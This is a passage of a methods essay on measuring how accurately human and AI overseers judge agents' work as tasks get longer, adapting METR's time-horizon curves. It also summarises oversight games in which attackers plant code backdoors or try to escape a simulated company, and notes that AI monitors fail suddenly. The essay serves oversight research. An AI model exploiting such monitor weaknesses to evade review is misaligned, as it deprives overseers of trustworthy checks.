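| 40 | 5 | 200 | 67 | 10 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 8.5 points |

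Eighty verdicts from 40 families are more informative than 1,000 verdicts from 20. A new family costs more than another attempt, because someone has to write the tasks, time people on them and build a scorer. Even so, it is often better to spend the money on more families, with two attempts per family in each length band (one sound and one faulty), than on five or ten attempts from each of fewer families.

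These margins apply to a single length band, and comparing bands is harder. Suppose accuracy is 85% in one band and 75% in another, and each band has its own 20 families with five attempts each. The margin on the ten-point difference is then 19 points, which is too wide to show whether accuracy fell at all. If the same 20 families span both bands, some of the variation between families cancels out. With a correlation of 0.4 between verdicts on the same family in different bands, the margin shrinks to 11 points.

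Verdicts also cluster by overseer. A study with one reviewer measures only that reviewer's accuracy, however many items she judges, so a claim about reviewers in general requires several of them. Likewise, 1,000 verdicts from one AI overseer are weak evidence about other models.

An agent's repeated runs on a task are also alike. Nguyen and Fithian found that when METR ran an agent several times on a task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A fifth attempt will therefore often repeat the mistake made in the first four.

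### How clustering removed a planted-defect result

The AI code-review study mentioned earlier, *We Fixed the Scorer First*, shows how much this matters. It used eight programs with planted defects, and each review setup reviewed every program three times. A setup that went over the code twice in each review found the defect in 22 of its 24 reviews, while one that went over it once found it in 14. A standard test that treats the reviews as independent gives a p-value of 0.017, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the setups were equally good.

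But there were only eight programs. The two-pass setup did better on five of them and equally well on the other three. If there were no real difference, each of the five could just as easily have gone the other way, and all five would favour the same setup with probability

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

That is above the usual threshold of 0.05. In another comparison, between a two-pass setup and an outside tool, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.109.

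The three reviews of each program tended to agree. In 21 of the 32 combinations of program and setup, all three reviews found the defect or all three missed it. In the one-pass setup, the estimated correlation between reviews of the same program was about 0.5, so the 24 reviews gave about as much information as 12 independent ones.

Chance differences between runs probably explain much of the original gap. Two setups used identical prompts for their first pass, but one found the defect in 15 reviews and the other in 20. The setup that finished with 22 had already found 20 before its second pass.

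The study was too small to detect a moderate benefit from a second pass, so it doesn't show that a second pass is useless. If a second pass helped on half of all programs and never hurt, an experiment would need 15 programs for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If it helped on 30% of them, the experiment would need 25. Reviewing the original eight programs more times wouldn't substitute for adding new ones.

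### When mistakes are rare

A good overseer may make almost no mistakes on short tasks, which makes her real error rate hard to measure. If she catches all 30 faulty items in a band, her miss rate could still be close to 10%, because someone who misses 10% of faults will catch 30 independent ones in a row about 4% of the time. The experimenter should report an upper limit of about 10% rather than a miss rate of zero.

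Calibration is even harder to measure. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that miscalibration is undetectable when the number of items with known answers, multiplied by the error rate, is below roughly 1. An overseer who is wrong on 2% of short tasks will make one mistake in 50 items on average. With far fewer than 50 items, it is impossible to determine whether her stated confidence of 98% is justified.

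Calibration estimates also improve slowly above that threshold. Halving their error takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times as many for accuracy estimates. For a model that got 16% of 14,042 exam questions wrong, Wang calculates that the smallest reliable difference is about 0.6 points for accuracy and 2.8 points for calibration. A study with a few hundred items can therefore estimate accuracy in each length band, but it may have to combine bands to get a useful estimate of calibration.

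Choosing which items to check by their stated confidence improves the calibration estimate. Wang shows that its error then shrinks as fast as the error in the accuracy estimate. In an oversight study with expensive expert references, the experimenter could collect all the overseers' verdicts first and then pay for references at the confidence levels where she has learned least. Those items would no longer be a random sample, so she would have to reweight them before using them to estimate accuracy.

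Wang proves that any method that relies on judgements without known answers, including one that uses AI judges, can be badly wrong about calibration in the worst case, however many judgements it collects.

### METR's curve for agents

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR assumes that its chance of success on a task of length t is

P(success) = logistic(β × (log h − log t)),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The curve falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones. It crosses 50% at h, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply it falls. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, using the family weights described earlier.

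The weights stop large families from dominating the fit but don't provide a margin of error. For that, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap:

1. Draw task families at random from the suite, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some families will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way, and then draw attempts within each task.
3. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve to this new dataset and record the horizon.
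4. Repeat many times. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons is the confidence interval.

Because whole families enter or leave together, the interval reflects how much the result depends on which families are in the suite. An oversight study can use the same procedure but should also draw overseers at random. If only four or five families reach the longest band, its interval will tend to be too narrow because the bootstrap can only reuse those few families.

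### Adapting the curve to oversight

METR's curve can't describe an overseer directly, because her accuracy doesn't fall to zero. Someone who guesses on an even mix of sound and faulty work is right half the time. She also makes occasional slips on very easy items, so her accuracy doesn't reach 100% either. A version with both limits is

A(t) = c + (1 − c − e) × logistic(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where c is the accuracy of guessing, e is the error rate on very easy items, h is the midpoint and b is the slope per doubling of task length.

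For example, with c = 0.5, e = 0.02, h = 4 hours and b = 0.6, the curve gives these accuracies:

| Task length | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 87% |
| 4 hours | 74% |
| 8 hours | 67% |
| 32 hours | 57% |

The midpoint is the task length at which accuracy is halfway between its limits, here 98% and 50%, so it is a 74% oversight horizon. To find the horizon at another accuracy level a, first calculate

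q = (a − c) / (1 − c − e),

and then

t = h × 2^(−ln(q/(1 − q))/b).

For 80% accuracy, q is 0.625 and the oversight horizon is about two hours and 13 minutes. This curve has no 50% oversight horizon because accuracy approaches 50% without reaching it.

With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of task length divides the odds inside the logistic function by about 1.8. METR found a similar factor for agents on its software and research tasks, but the factor for overseers could be very different.

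Experimenters will rarely have enough data to estimate all four numbers well. They can set c, the lower limit, to 0.5 if they balance the mix of sound and faulty work or fit balanced accuracy. They can estimate e from a separate set of very easy items and use the main data to estimate only h and b. This lower limit assumes that accuracy won't fall below 50%, but an assistant that argues persuasively for the wrong verdict could push it lower. If accuracy in the longest bands is clearly below c, the experimenter should drop the limit and report each band's accuracy as measured.

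### Fitting the catch rate and false-alarm rate separately

The same accuracy curve can hide opposite problems. Here are two hypothetical overseers:

| | Catch rate, short tasks | False-alarm rate, short tasks | Catch rate, long tasks | False-alarm rate, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 90% | 5% | 90% | 45% |
| Overseer B | 90% | 5% | 50% | 5% |

Both overseers' balanced accuracy falls from 92.5% to 72.5%, but they make different mistakes on long tasks. A still catches most faults but blocks nearly half of the good work, while B lets half the faulty work through. A company could manage A's mistakes by sending the work she flags to a second reviewer. That wouldn't help with B, because the faults she misses are in the work she approves.

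One regression can fit both rates. Let x be the log₂ of task length, and let z be 1 for faulty work and 0 for sound work. The log odds that the overseer flags an item are then

a₀ + a₁x + z(d₀ + d₁x).

The a₁ term measures whether she flags more sound work as tasks get longer, and the d₁ term measures whether she gets better or worse at telling faulty work from sound work. The experimenter can put the fitted rates into the formula given earlier to calculate accuracy for any agent's failure rate.

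Each rate uses only part of the data, but when the data are clustered, this can reduce precision only slightly. With 20 families, 50 faulty attempts and the same correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on a catch rate of 75% is about 16 points.

### How much METR's choices affected its results

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure and tested how much its results depended on other choices. The mistake was a regularization penalty that made every agent's curve shallower. Strong agents succeed on most of the suite, so a shallower curve through their results crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

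The same mistake would affect an oversight curve. If an overseer is accurate in most of the bands tested, a penalty on the slope will tend to make the estimate of her midpoint too long. Some common statistical software adds such a penalty by default, so the experimenter has to check that it is off.

METR's other tests had larger effects on Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the suite at the time:

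| Analysis | 50% horizon | Similar check for an oversight curve |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 hours | |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | Fit the curve with and without e |
| Give every agent the same slope | Just over 8 hours | Compare shared and separate slopes |
| Leave out public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes | Leave out each task family in turn |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | Add noise to the lengths and refit |

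In the second row, better results on short tasks produce a shorter 50% horizon. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so an unexpected failure there strongly affects the fit. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood that METR maximizes by as much as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. Such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Removing them makes the curve steeper and nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

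The oversight formula includes e because overseers also make careless mistakes on easy items, perhaps more often than agents do. METR tried a similar limit of 99.5% for agents.

The public tasks in the fourth row are only about 15% of the suite, but they include all five of the machine-learning research tasks in that version. Opus 4.6 did especially well on these long tasks, and METR thinks the large change shows how much a few tasks can matter. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks. In an oversight study, one or two unusually easy task families in the longest length band could make accuracy appear to stay steady as tasks get longer.

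METR also tried other shapes, including curves with thicker tails, rolling averages and flexible lines that can only go down. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. They mostly stayed within the original confidence interval, which was very wide. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

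A curve with only two parameters also links horizons that ought to be separate. In an earlier note, METR pointed out that better performance on tasks an agent rarely solves can lower its estimated 80% horizon, because the same slope has to fit both ends of the curve. An oversight study that needs a 95% horizon should therefore collect many items where accuracy is near 95% and check that the curve fits the measured accuracy there.

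### Shared or separate slopes

To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results for the missing family. The curve with a single slope for all agents predicted best on both of METR's measures, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each agent added more noise than information.

A good starting point for comparing two oversight schemes is to assume that their accuracy curves have the same slope and limits. The difference between them is then a single number, the shift in the midpoint. For example, if AI help moves the midpoint from four hours to eight, overseers with help can judge tasks twice as long with the same accuracy.

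But a shared slope could hide the most important result, which is whether AI help improves accuracy on long tasks or only on short ones. Some overseers might also fail suddenly, like two of the AI monitors in Xu's experiment. The experimenter should fit the curve with shared slopes and with separate slopes, then check which version better predicts families left out of the fit.

She should also test competing schemes on the same items. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual horizon estimates, because the models' results are correlated. Similarly, an unusually hard set of migrations would lower both schemes' scores but have less effect on the difference between them.

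### Noise in the task lengths

The task lengths on the curve's horizontal axis are only estimates. METR compared people who did the same tasks and estimated that 80% of individual completion times are within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length. For tasks that nobody had completed, METR used estimated times instead, and the factor was about 4. A task estimated this way at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32.

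These errors make the curve too shallow, because each length band contains some items that belong in another. The effect is larger when the errors are large relative to the range of lengths. Suppose a study's tasks are spread evenly across the doublings from 15 minutes to 32 hours. With METR's level of noise, a standard approximation suggests that the fitted slope would be about 36% too shallow if every length were an estimate, and about 9% too shallow if each were the average of three successful completion times. A true slope of 0.6 would appear as 0.38 in the first case and 0.54 in the second.

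In a shallow curve, accuracy appears to start falling earlier and to keep falling for longer, so the estimated horizon for a demanding level such as 90% will tend to be too short. The tasks with the longest labels are also more likely to have overestimated lengths. If overseers do well on those tasks, the study will overstate the length of the work they judged correctly.

METR tried to correct for this noise with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). This method adds random errors to the task lengths, refits the curve and records how the horizon changes. It then extends the trend backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% with the standard curve but only 6% with a shared slope, and the two corrected estimates were nearly equal. These results are another reason to try a shared slope.

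The correction is very uncertain. METR couldn't rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. As a simpler check, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. An experimenter can run both checks on an oversight curve, but measured times for the longest tasks would be more useful.

### Where the curve may be flat

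The formulas so far assume that each doubling of task length has the same effect on the log odds. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer. All 26 AI systems shared the same spline. METR had tried a separate spline for each system without improving its predictions, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that theirs did better because the systems shared it.

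A second version used item-response theory, a method developed for analysing exams. It estimated each task's difficulty from the performance of all the systems, and treated that difficulty as the sum of the spline's value at the task's length, an effect of the task's family, and a remainder specific to the task. It also allowed repeated runs to be correlated. On task families left out of the fit, both versions predicted better than the shared-slope curve on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures.

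Difficulty for AI systems rose in close to a straight line, except between two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Extending an agent's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

An oversight curve could have flat regions too, perhaps at other lengths. Suppose accuracy is 81% on two-minute tasks and 79% on 30-minute tasks. A one-point improvement could then nearly quadruple the 80% oversight horizon, from about eight minutes to 30. Reporting only the horizon could make this small improvement look large. Experimenters should therefore show the whole curve alongside any horizon, and say how far the horizon would move if accuracy changed by a point or two.

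With enough items, researchers can also estimate how hard each item is to judge and plot that against task length, as Nguyen and Fithian did. If items of the same length vary widely in difficulty, length is a weak guide to oversight accuracy, even if the average curve falls smoothly.

Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length also affects what a horizon means. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length and ignore this variation. Nguyen and Fithian's second model averages over the variation, yet its curves for the strongest systems nearly match the simpler ones. The tenfold figure may therefore depend on Moss's other assumptions.

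Overseers' average accuracy can differ from their accuracy on a typical item. Suppose they are right on 95% of the easier eight-hour items and 55% of the harder ones, with equal numbers of each. Their average accuracy is 75%, but a model that placed a typical item midway between the two groups in log odds would give 83% for that item. A company that reviews a mixture of work needs the average, so the experimenter should state which of the two the curve shows.

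### What uncertain human times do and don't change

METR calculates its confidence intervals as if each task's human time were exact. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in those times, and the intervals for agents' horizons widened by only 14%. This is compatible with METR's much larger noise correction, because an error can shift an estimate substantially without widening its interval much. The result suggests that an oversight study will usually narrow its intervals more by adding task families than by timing more people on tasks that already have several recorded times.

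Systematic errors are more serious. If all the recorded times were too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, agents' horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. In an oversight curve, this error would move the midpoint from four hours to about nine, or to less than two, without changing the slope. It wouldn't affect a comparison between two schemes on the same tasks, but it could mislead people who compare oversight horizons from studies that timed different kinds of people, or who use a single study to set a company rule such as "no unreviewed tasks over four hours".

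ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have timed stronger people on harder tasks, a bias that couldn't be tested with the available data. In an oversight study, this bias would make the length labels on long tasks too short. The same fall in accuracy would then appear to happen over fewer doublings, and the curve would look too steep. An experimenter can check for this by having some people complete tasks in several length bands.

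## Predicting accuracy on tasks longer than those tested

Two curves can fit the same verdicts about equally well and still give very different forecasts for longer tasks. Suppose a study covers tasks from 15 minutes to eight hours, and a company wants to know how accurate the same overseer would be on a 160-hour task, about a month of full-time work. Curve A is the logistic curve from the previous section, with a lower limit of 50%, a midpoint of four hours and a slope of 0.6. Curve B levels off at 70%:

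B(t) = 0.70 + 0.26 × logistic(1.2 × (log₂ 1.5 − log₂ t)),

where t is in hours.

| Task length | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 87% |
| 4 hours | 74% | 74% |
| 8 hours | 67% | 71% |
| 160 hours | 52% | 70% |

Within the tested range, the curves differ most at eight hours, by four percentage points. With 100 independent verdicts in that band, the margin of error is about nine points, so the data can't show which curve is right. At 160 hours, the overseer would do barely better than guessing under curve A but would be right 70% of the time under curve B.

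### What each shape assumes

The logistic curve treats every doubling of task length alike, so it assumes that going from 80 to 160 hours matters as much as going from one hour to two. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why difficulty for agents should keep rising this way on tasks longer than METR's. The actual curve may be unusually flat or steep there, and a good fit to the existing tasks wouldn't reveal it.

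A simpler assumption is that failure is equally likely in every minute of the task. Ord (2025) proposed this for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measuring task length by the minutes a person would need. Under this assumption, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Each agent therefore has a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon should be about a third as long, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

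Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. It fitted human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, which is eight times as long. Their actual success rate was above 20%, more than three times the prediction.

For an overseer, a constant failure rate could mean that each extra hour of work carries the same risk that she loses the thread, after which she guesses. With the same limits as curve A and a half-life of H, her accuracy is

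A(t) = 0.5 + 0.48 × 2^(−t/H).

The Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts, lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. It replaces t/H with (t/H)ᵏ. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton (2026) fitted this curve to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for people. This result persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

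Accuracy has a lasting floor, as in curve B, only if the overseer can settle some items at any task length. Suppose she can settle 40% of the items with a final check, such as counting the records in the new database, and guesses on the rest. Her accuracy can't fall below 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, however long the tasks get.

In the next table, the half-life and Weibull curves have the same limits and four-hour midpoint as curve A.

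| Curve | 8 hours | 32 hours | 160 hours | 95% oversight horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (curve A) | 67% | 57% | 52% | 11 minutes |
| Constant failure rate | 62% | 50% | 50% | 22 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 67% | 54% | 50% | 5 minutes |
| Floor at 70% (curve B) | 71% | 70% | 70% | 14 minutes |

For the longest tasks, the choice between a logistic and a Weibull curve hardly matters, because both end near chance accuracy. The level of the floor matters much more. For short tasks, the choice of curve matters more than the floor, and the 95% horizon differs between the two curves by a factor of more than four. Ord makes a similar point about agents, whose 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's logistic curve.

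### Which observations would tell the curves apart

A band of 32-hour tasks is the best test for a floor, since curves A and B differ there by 13 points. The experimenter can also look at which items the overseer still judges correctly on long tasks. If there is a floor, these should mostly be items that a quick check can settle. If they are scattered at random, she is probably guessing, and an apparent floor of 70% may be luck.

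A constant failure rate predicts a sharper fall in accuracy around the midpoint than the logistic curve does. With the figures above, its predicted accuracy is three percentage points higher at one hour and five points lower at eight hours, so a study needs many items near those lengths to detect the difference.

The logistic and Weibull curves are harder to tell apart. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted better for seven AI models and the Weibull curve for another seven. In March 2026, METR found that the two curves predicted results on left-out task families about equally well. They differ mainly on very short tasks, where failures are rare, and Hamilton estimates that detecting a difference between such low failure rates could take more than 10,000 tasks. A study that only needs a forecast for long tasks does not have to determine which curve is better.

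Some overseers' accuracy may not follow a smooth curve as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of increasing length in 36 combinations of model and task. A constant failure rate fitted best in 28. In the others, accuracy followed a threshold or cliff pattern, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length. Two of the AI monitors in Xu's experiment failed in a similar way. If an overseer scores 97% in every length band tested, the data can't rule out a sharp drop just beyond the longest one.

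Estimating both limits of the curve from the data works only if the study includes tasks near both ends. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* tried this on METR's data without the single-step tasks and got an upper limit of 70%, which would mean that agents fail 30% of even the most trivial tasks.

### Why a flattening curve is ambiguous

A Weibull curve with k below 1 suggests that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, but the same curve can arise from a mix of tasks with different constant failure rates. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of 16 hours. In the first hour, 27% of attempts fail. By the 17th hour, nearly all the surviving attempts are at tasks of the second kind, so only about 4% fail in that hour, even though the failure rate for each kind of task hasn't changed.

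Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the logistic and Weibull curves can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however precisely researchers measure the curves. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, because if the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed at a given length equals the chance that one run succeeds at twice that length.

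In METR's older data, the five strongest models succeeded twice more often than this predicts. Under several assumptions that Zhao couldn't check, this result is evidence against a failure rate that stays constant or falls within a task. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times.

An oversight study can use the same test by giving each item to two overseers who don't confer. It should count only planted errors that they name correctly, because lucky guesses would distort the comparison. Suppose a single overseer names 60% of the errors in two-hour tasks and 40% in four-hour tasks. If the failure rate is constant, both overseers should name the error in 40% of the two-hour tasks. If they both name it in 55%, they are mostly finding the same easy errors, and the accuracy curve depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard errors.

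The forecast can still be valid for longer tasks with a similar mix of easy and hard errors. But if forty-hour projects contain a larger share of hard errors than eight-hour ones, accuracy will fall faster than the curve predicts.

### Testing a forecast before using it

An experimenter can find out how far her forecasts are reliable by pretending that she hasn't tested her longest tasks. For a study with tasks from 15 minutes to 32 hours, the procedure is:

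1. Hold out the bands at 8, 16 and 32 hours. Before anyone sees the verdicts from those bands, register the candidate curves, the fitting method and the rule for deciding whether a forecast has held.
2. Fit every candidate curve to the tasks of up to four hours.
3. Forecast accuracy in each held-out band, with an interval that allows for sampling error in both the shorter bands and the held-out one.
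4. Score the forecasts, and compare them with the simple prediction that accuracy will stay at its four-hour level.
5. Report the largest multiple of the fitted range at which forecasts held. Here the three bands test multiples of 2, 4 and 8.

The rule in the first step needs to require both that the observed accuracy falls inside the forecast's 80% interval and that the interval is no wider than a set maximum, such as 20 points. The maximum is needed because a forecast of "between 50% and 95%" will nearly always hold and is of little use. For the score, she can use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a correct verdict and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Nguyen and Fithian used it as one of their measures for comparing curves for agents.

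Suppose the truth is curve B, but the experimenter registered only a logistic curve with a 50% lower limit. If her fit to the shorter tasks matches curve A, the forecasts turn out as follows:

| Held-out band | Multiple of fitted range | Forecast | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2 | 67% | 71% | 4 points |
| 16 hours | 4 | 61% | 70% | 9 points |
| 32 hours | 8 | 57% | 70% | 13 points |

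Her forecasts were correct to within ten points at multiples of 2 and 4, but not at 8. She can now refit the curve to all her data and forecast up to four times 32 hours, or 128 hours. The company's 160-hour task lies beyond that limit, and she should say so. METR similarly warned that its measurements of agents above 16 hours were unreliable.

One accurate forecast at four times the longest task length in the fit is weak evidence, so she should repeat the exercise with other cut-offs, such as fitting on tasks of up to one hour and forecasting accuracy at four hours. She should also hold out entire task families, because forecasting accuracy on a forty-table migration is easier if the fit already includes the one-table version, and the company may care about work that resembles nothing in the study. Even if forecasts hold from 1 hour to 4 and from 4 to 16, they may fail from 32 to 128, because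 longer tasks can involve new kinds of error.

The final forecast should be a range across all the curves that passed the test. In the original example, it would be 50% to 70% at 160 hours, before accounting for sampling error. To include sampling error, the experimenter can refit each of these curves to every bootstrap sample and pool the forecasts. She shouldn't narrow the range by choosing the curve that best fits the short tasks, because all four curves could fit those tasks well. If an assistant might mislead the overseer, the range should also extend below 50%.

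### Adding a few very long tasks

Separating two curves can take far fewer verdicts on long tasks, where the curves are far apart, than on short ones. The next table shows how many independent verdicts a study needs for an 80% chance of rejecting curve A if curve B is true. The expert hours use the earlier estimate of 2.54 times the task length per item, without disputes.

| Band | Gap between the curves | Independent verdicts needed | Expert hours |
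|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4 points | 896 | 18,000 |
| 32 hours | 13 points | 104 | 8,500 |
| 160 hours | 18 points | 57 | 23,000 |

The 32-hour band costs less than half as much as the eight-hour band, even though each item is four times as long. The 160-hour band is the most expensive, but it measures the accuracy the company wants to know and doesn't depend on a choice of curve. Planted errors would reduce the cost in every band.

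A smaller band also narrows the forecast. Suppose the experimenter considers curves A and B equally likely and can collect 60 independent verdicts. If she collects them all at eight hours and 43 are correct, the odds move only to 1.35 to 1 in favour of B. If she collects them all at 32 hours and 42 are correct, the odds become about 9 to 1, and her average forecast for 160 hours rises from 61% to 68%. These odds exaggerate what she has learned, because the true floor could be somewhere between 50% and 70%, but the 32-hour band is still more informative than the eight-hour band.

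METR saw something similar with agents when it more than doubled its number of long tasks in TH1.1. Its estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 changed little, from 4.8 hours to 5.3, but the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 21 hours to 12.

Results from a length range with few tasks can also mislead. *How to game the METR plot* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet received a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and this pulled the curve down. The few very long tasks in an oversight study should therefore come from several unrelated families.

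### When the overseer and the agent change too

The forecast so far changes only the task length. Companies often want to know instead how accurately next year's overseers will judge next year's agents' work. Accuracy can rise in one forecast and fall in the other.

Suppose curve A describes an AI overseer today, with a midpoint of four hours, and the agent's 50% time horizon is also four hours. Over the next year, the agent's horizon doubles every four months, reaching 32 hours, while the overseer's midpoint doubles every six months, reaching 16 hours. If the rest of the curve stays the same, accuracy on four-hour tasks rises from 74% to 87%, but accuracy on tasks at the agent's horizon falls from 74% to 67%. Someone who tracks a fixed set of tasks would report that oversight is improving, even though the overseer approves more bad work on tasks at the limit of what the agent can do.

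The first forecast requires only that the curve keep its shape on longer tasks. The second also requires that past rates of improvement continue and that new agents' mistakes be about as subtle as old agents' mistakes. The second forecast also goes out of date quickly, because agents are improving fast. According to METR, their time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its first paper on them.

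*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes the second kind of forecast, but over the gap in ability between overseer and agent instead of over task length. Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play four games, in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to prevent it:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
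|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify the one hidden killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden malicious change | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

For each game, they gave every model one rating as an overseer and another as an attacker. If the ratings in a match are E_o and E_a, the overseer wins with probability

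1 / (1 + 10^((E_a − E_o)/400)).

Equal ratings give her a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points in the game gives her 9%. The researchers then modelled each rating as a function of general ability g, measured by the model's score on the public ranking Chatbot Arena:

- E = E_low if g is below g₁
- E = E_low + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E_high if g is above g₂

α measures how much extra ability helps. The researchers kept the flat parts only where they improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

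The success rates in the table apply to a chain of overseers with the best number of steps. Every step has to succeed, so two steps at 72% each would give 52% overall. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time, though it is far higher than the rates for the other games. In Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than attackers did, yet their estimated success was the lowest, because success also depends on the starting difference between the two sides.

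These estimates are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The 400-point figures rely on the assumption that the fitted lines continue beyond that range and never level off. Curves A and B differ in the same kind of assumption.

The percentages therefore don't carry over to long tasks. The games were short, the debates used sets of 20 questions, and there is no way to convert rating points into hours. The success rate can also change for unexpected reasons. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder for the overseer to detect.

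The idea of measuring overseers and agents separately does carry over. In the logistic curve for oversight, the midpoint h could depend on the general ability of the overseer, g_o, and of the agent, g_a:

log₂ h = a + m_o g_o − m_a g_a.

To estimate m_o and m_a, an experimenter would test several overseers on work from several agents in every length band. She could then fit the formula to the older agents and score its forecasts for the newest ones, as she did with the longest tasks. If m_o and m_a are equal, an improvement that both sides share does not move the midpoint. If the midpoint stays at curve A's four hours while an agent's own horizon grows from four hours to eight, the overseer's accuracy on tasks at that horizon would fall from 74% to 67%.

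## Whether tasks with known answers represent those without

An oversight study can only use work for which the experimenter can establish the correct verdict. Companies also need overseers for work that nobody can grade with confidence, such as a research plan or advice on which product to build. If that work is harder to judge, the accuracy curve from even a careful study could greatly overstate how accurately overseers judge it.

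The argument for expecting this has five steps:

1. A task enters the study only if the experimenter can find out whether the work is sound.
2. She can usually find out because the task has clear criteria for success, such as a target speed or a list of records that must survive a migration.
3. Clear criteria also help the overseer. Even if she never sees the scorer, she knows what to look for.
4. Longer work has clear criteria less often. As Lee points out, goals may change while people work on a project.
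5. The study therefore tests overseers on the easier part of the work, and this part becomes less typical as tasks get longer.

Naam makes a similar complaint about agent benchmarks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that mechanical scoring favours clearly defined tasks over the messier ones found in real work.

The size of the problem depends on how much work the study leaves out. Let u be the share of work whose correct verdict nobody can establish, A_k the overseer's accuracy on the rest, and A_u her unknown accuracy on the part left out. Her accuracy on all the work is

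A = (1 − u)A_k + uA_u.

These figures are invented:

| Task length | Share left out (u) | Measured accuracy (A_k) | Accuracy on all work if she guesses on the part left out | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | 90% | 88% | 86–91% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 85% | 78% | 68–88% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 80% | 65% | 40–90% |

Measured accuracy falls by 10 points, while accuracy on all the work might fall by 23 points or not at all. More verdicts on the same kind of task wouldn't narrow the range in the last column. (Some open-ended work has no single correct verdict, and accuracy isn't a meaningful measure for it.)

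The argument is weakest where the experimenter knows the answer for a reason that doesn't help the overseer. For example, she can take a vague research plan and add a fault, such as testing a model on its own training data. She then knows the plan is faulty, even though nobody could say what the ideal plan would be. But she can't establish that the original plan was sound, so for open-ended work she can measure how often overseers catch faults much more easily than how often they raise false alarms.

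### Testing the objection

The simplest reply is to hide the easy check from the overseer. In the customer database task, the experimenter can keep the correct new database secret, so the overseer has to judge the code without it. However, the task still has unusually clear instructions.

An experimenter can measure how much clear criteria help by having all overseers judge the same work, but giving half of them a full list of requirements and the other half only the client's original request. If accuracy is 85% with the list and 70% without it, the list raises accuracy by 15 percentage points at that task length. The faults in the work should be ones that any reasonable client would object to, because otherwise work that fails the list might still satisfy the original request.

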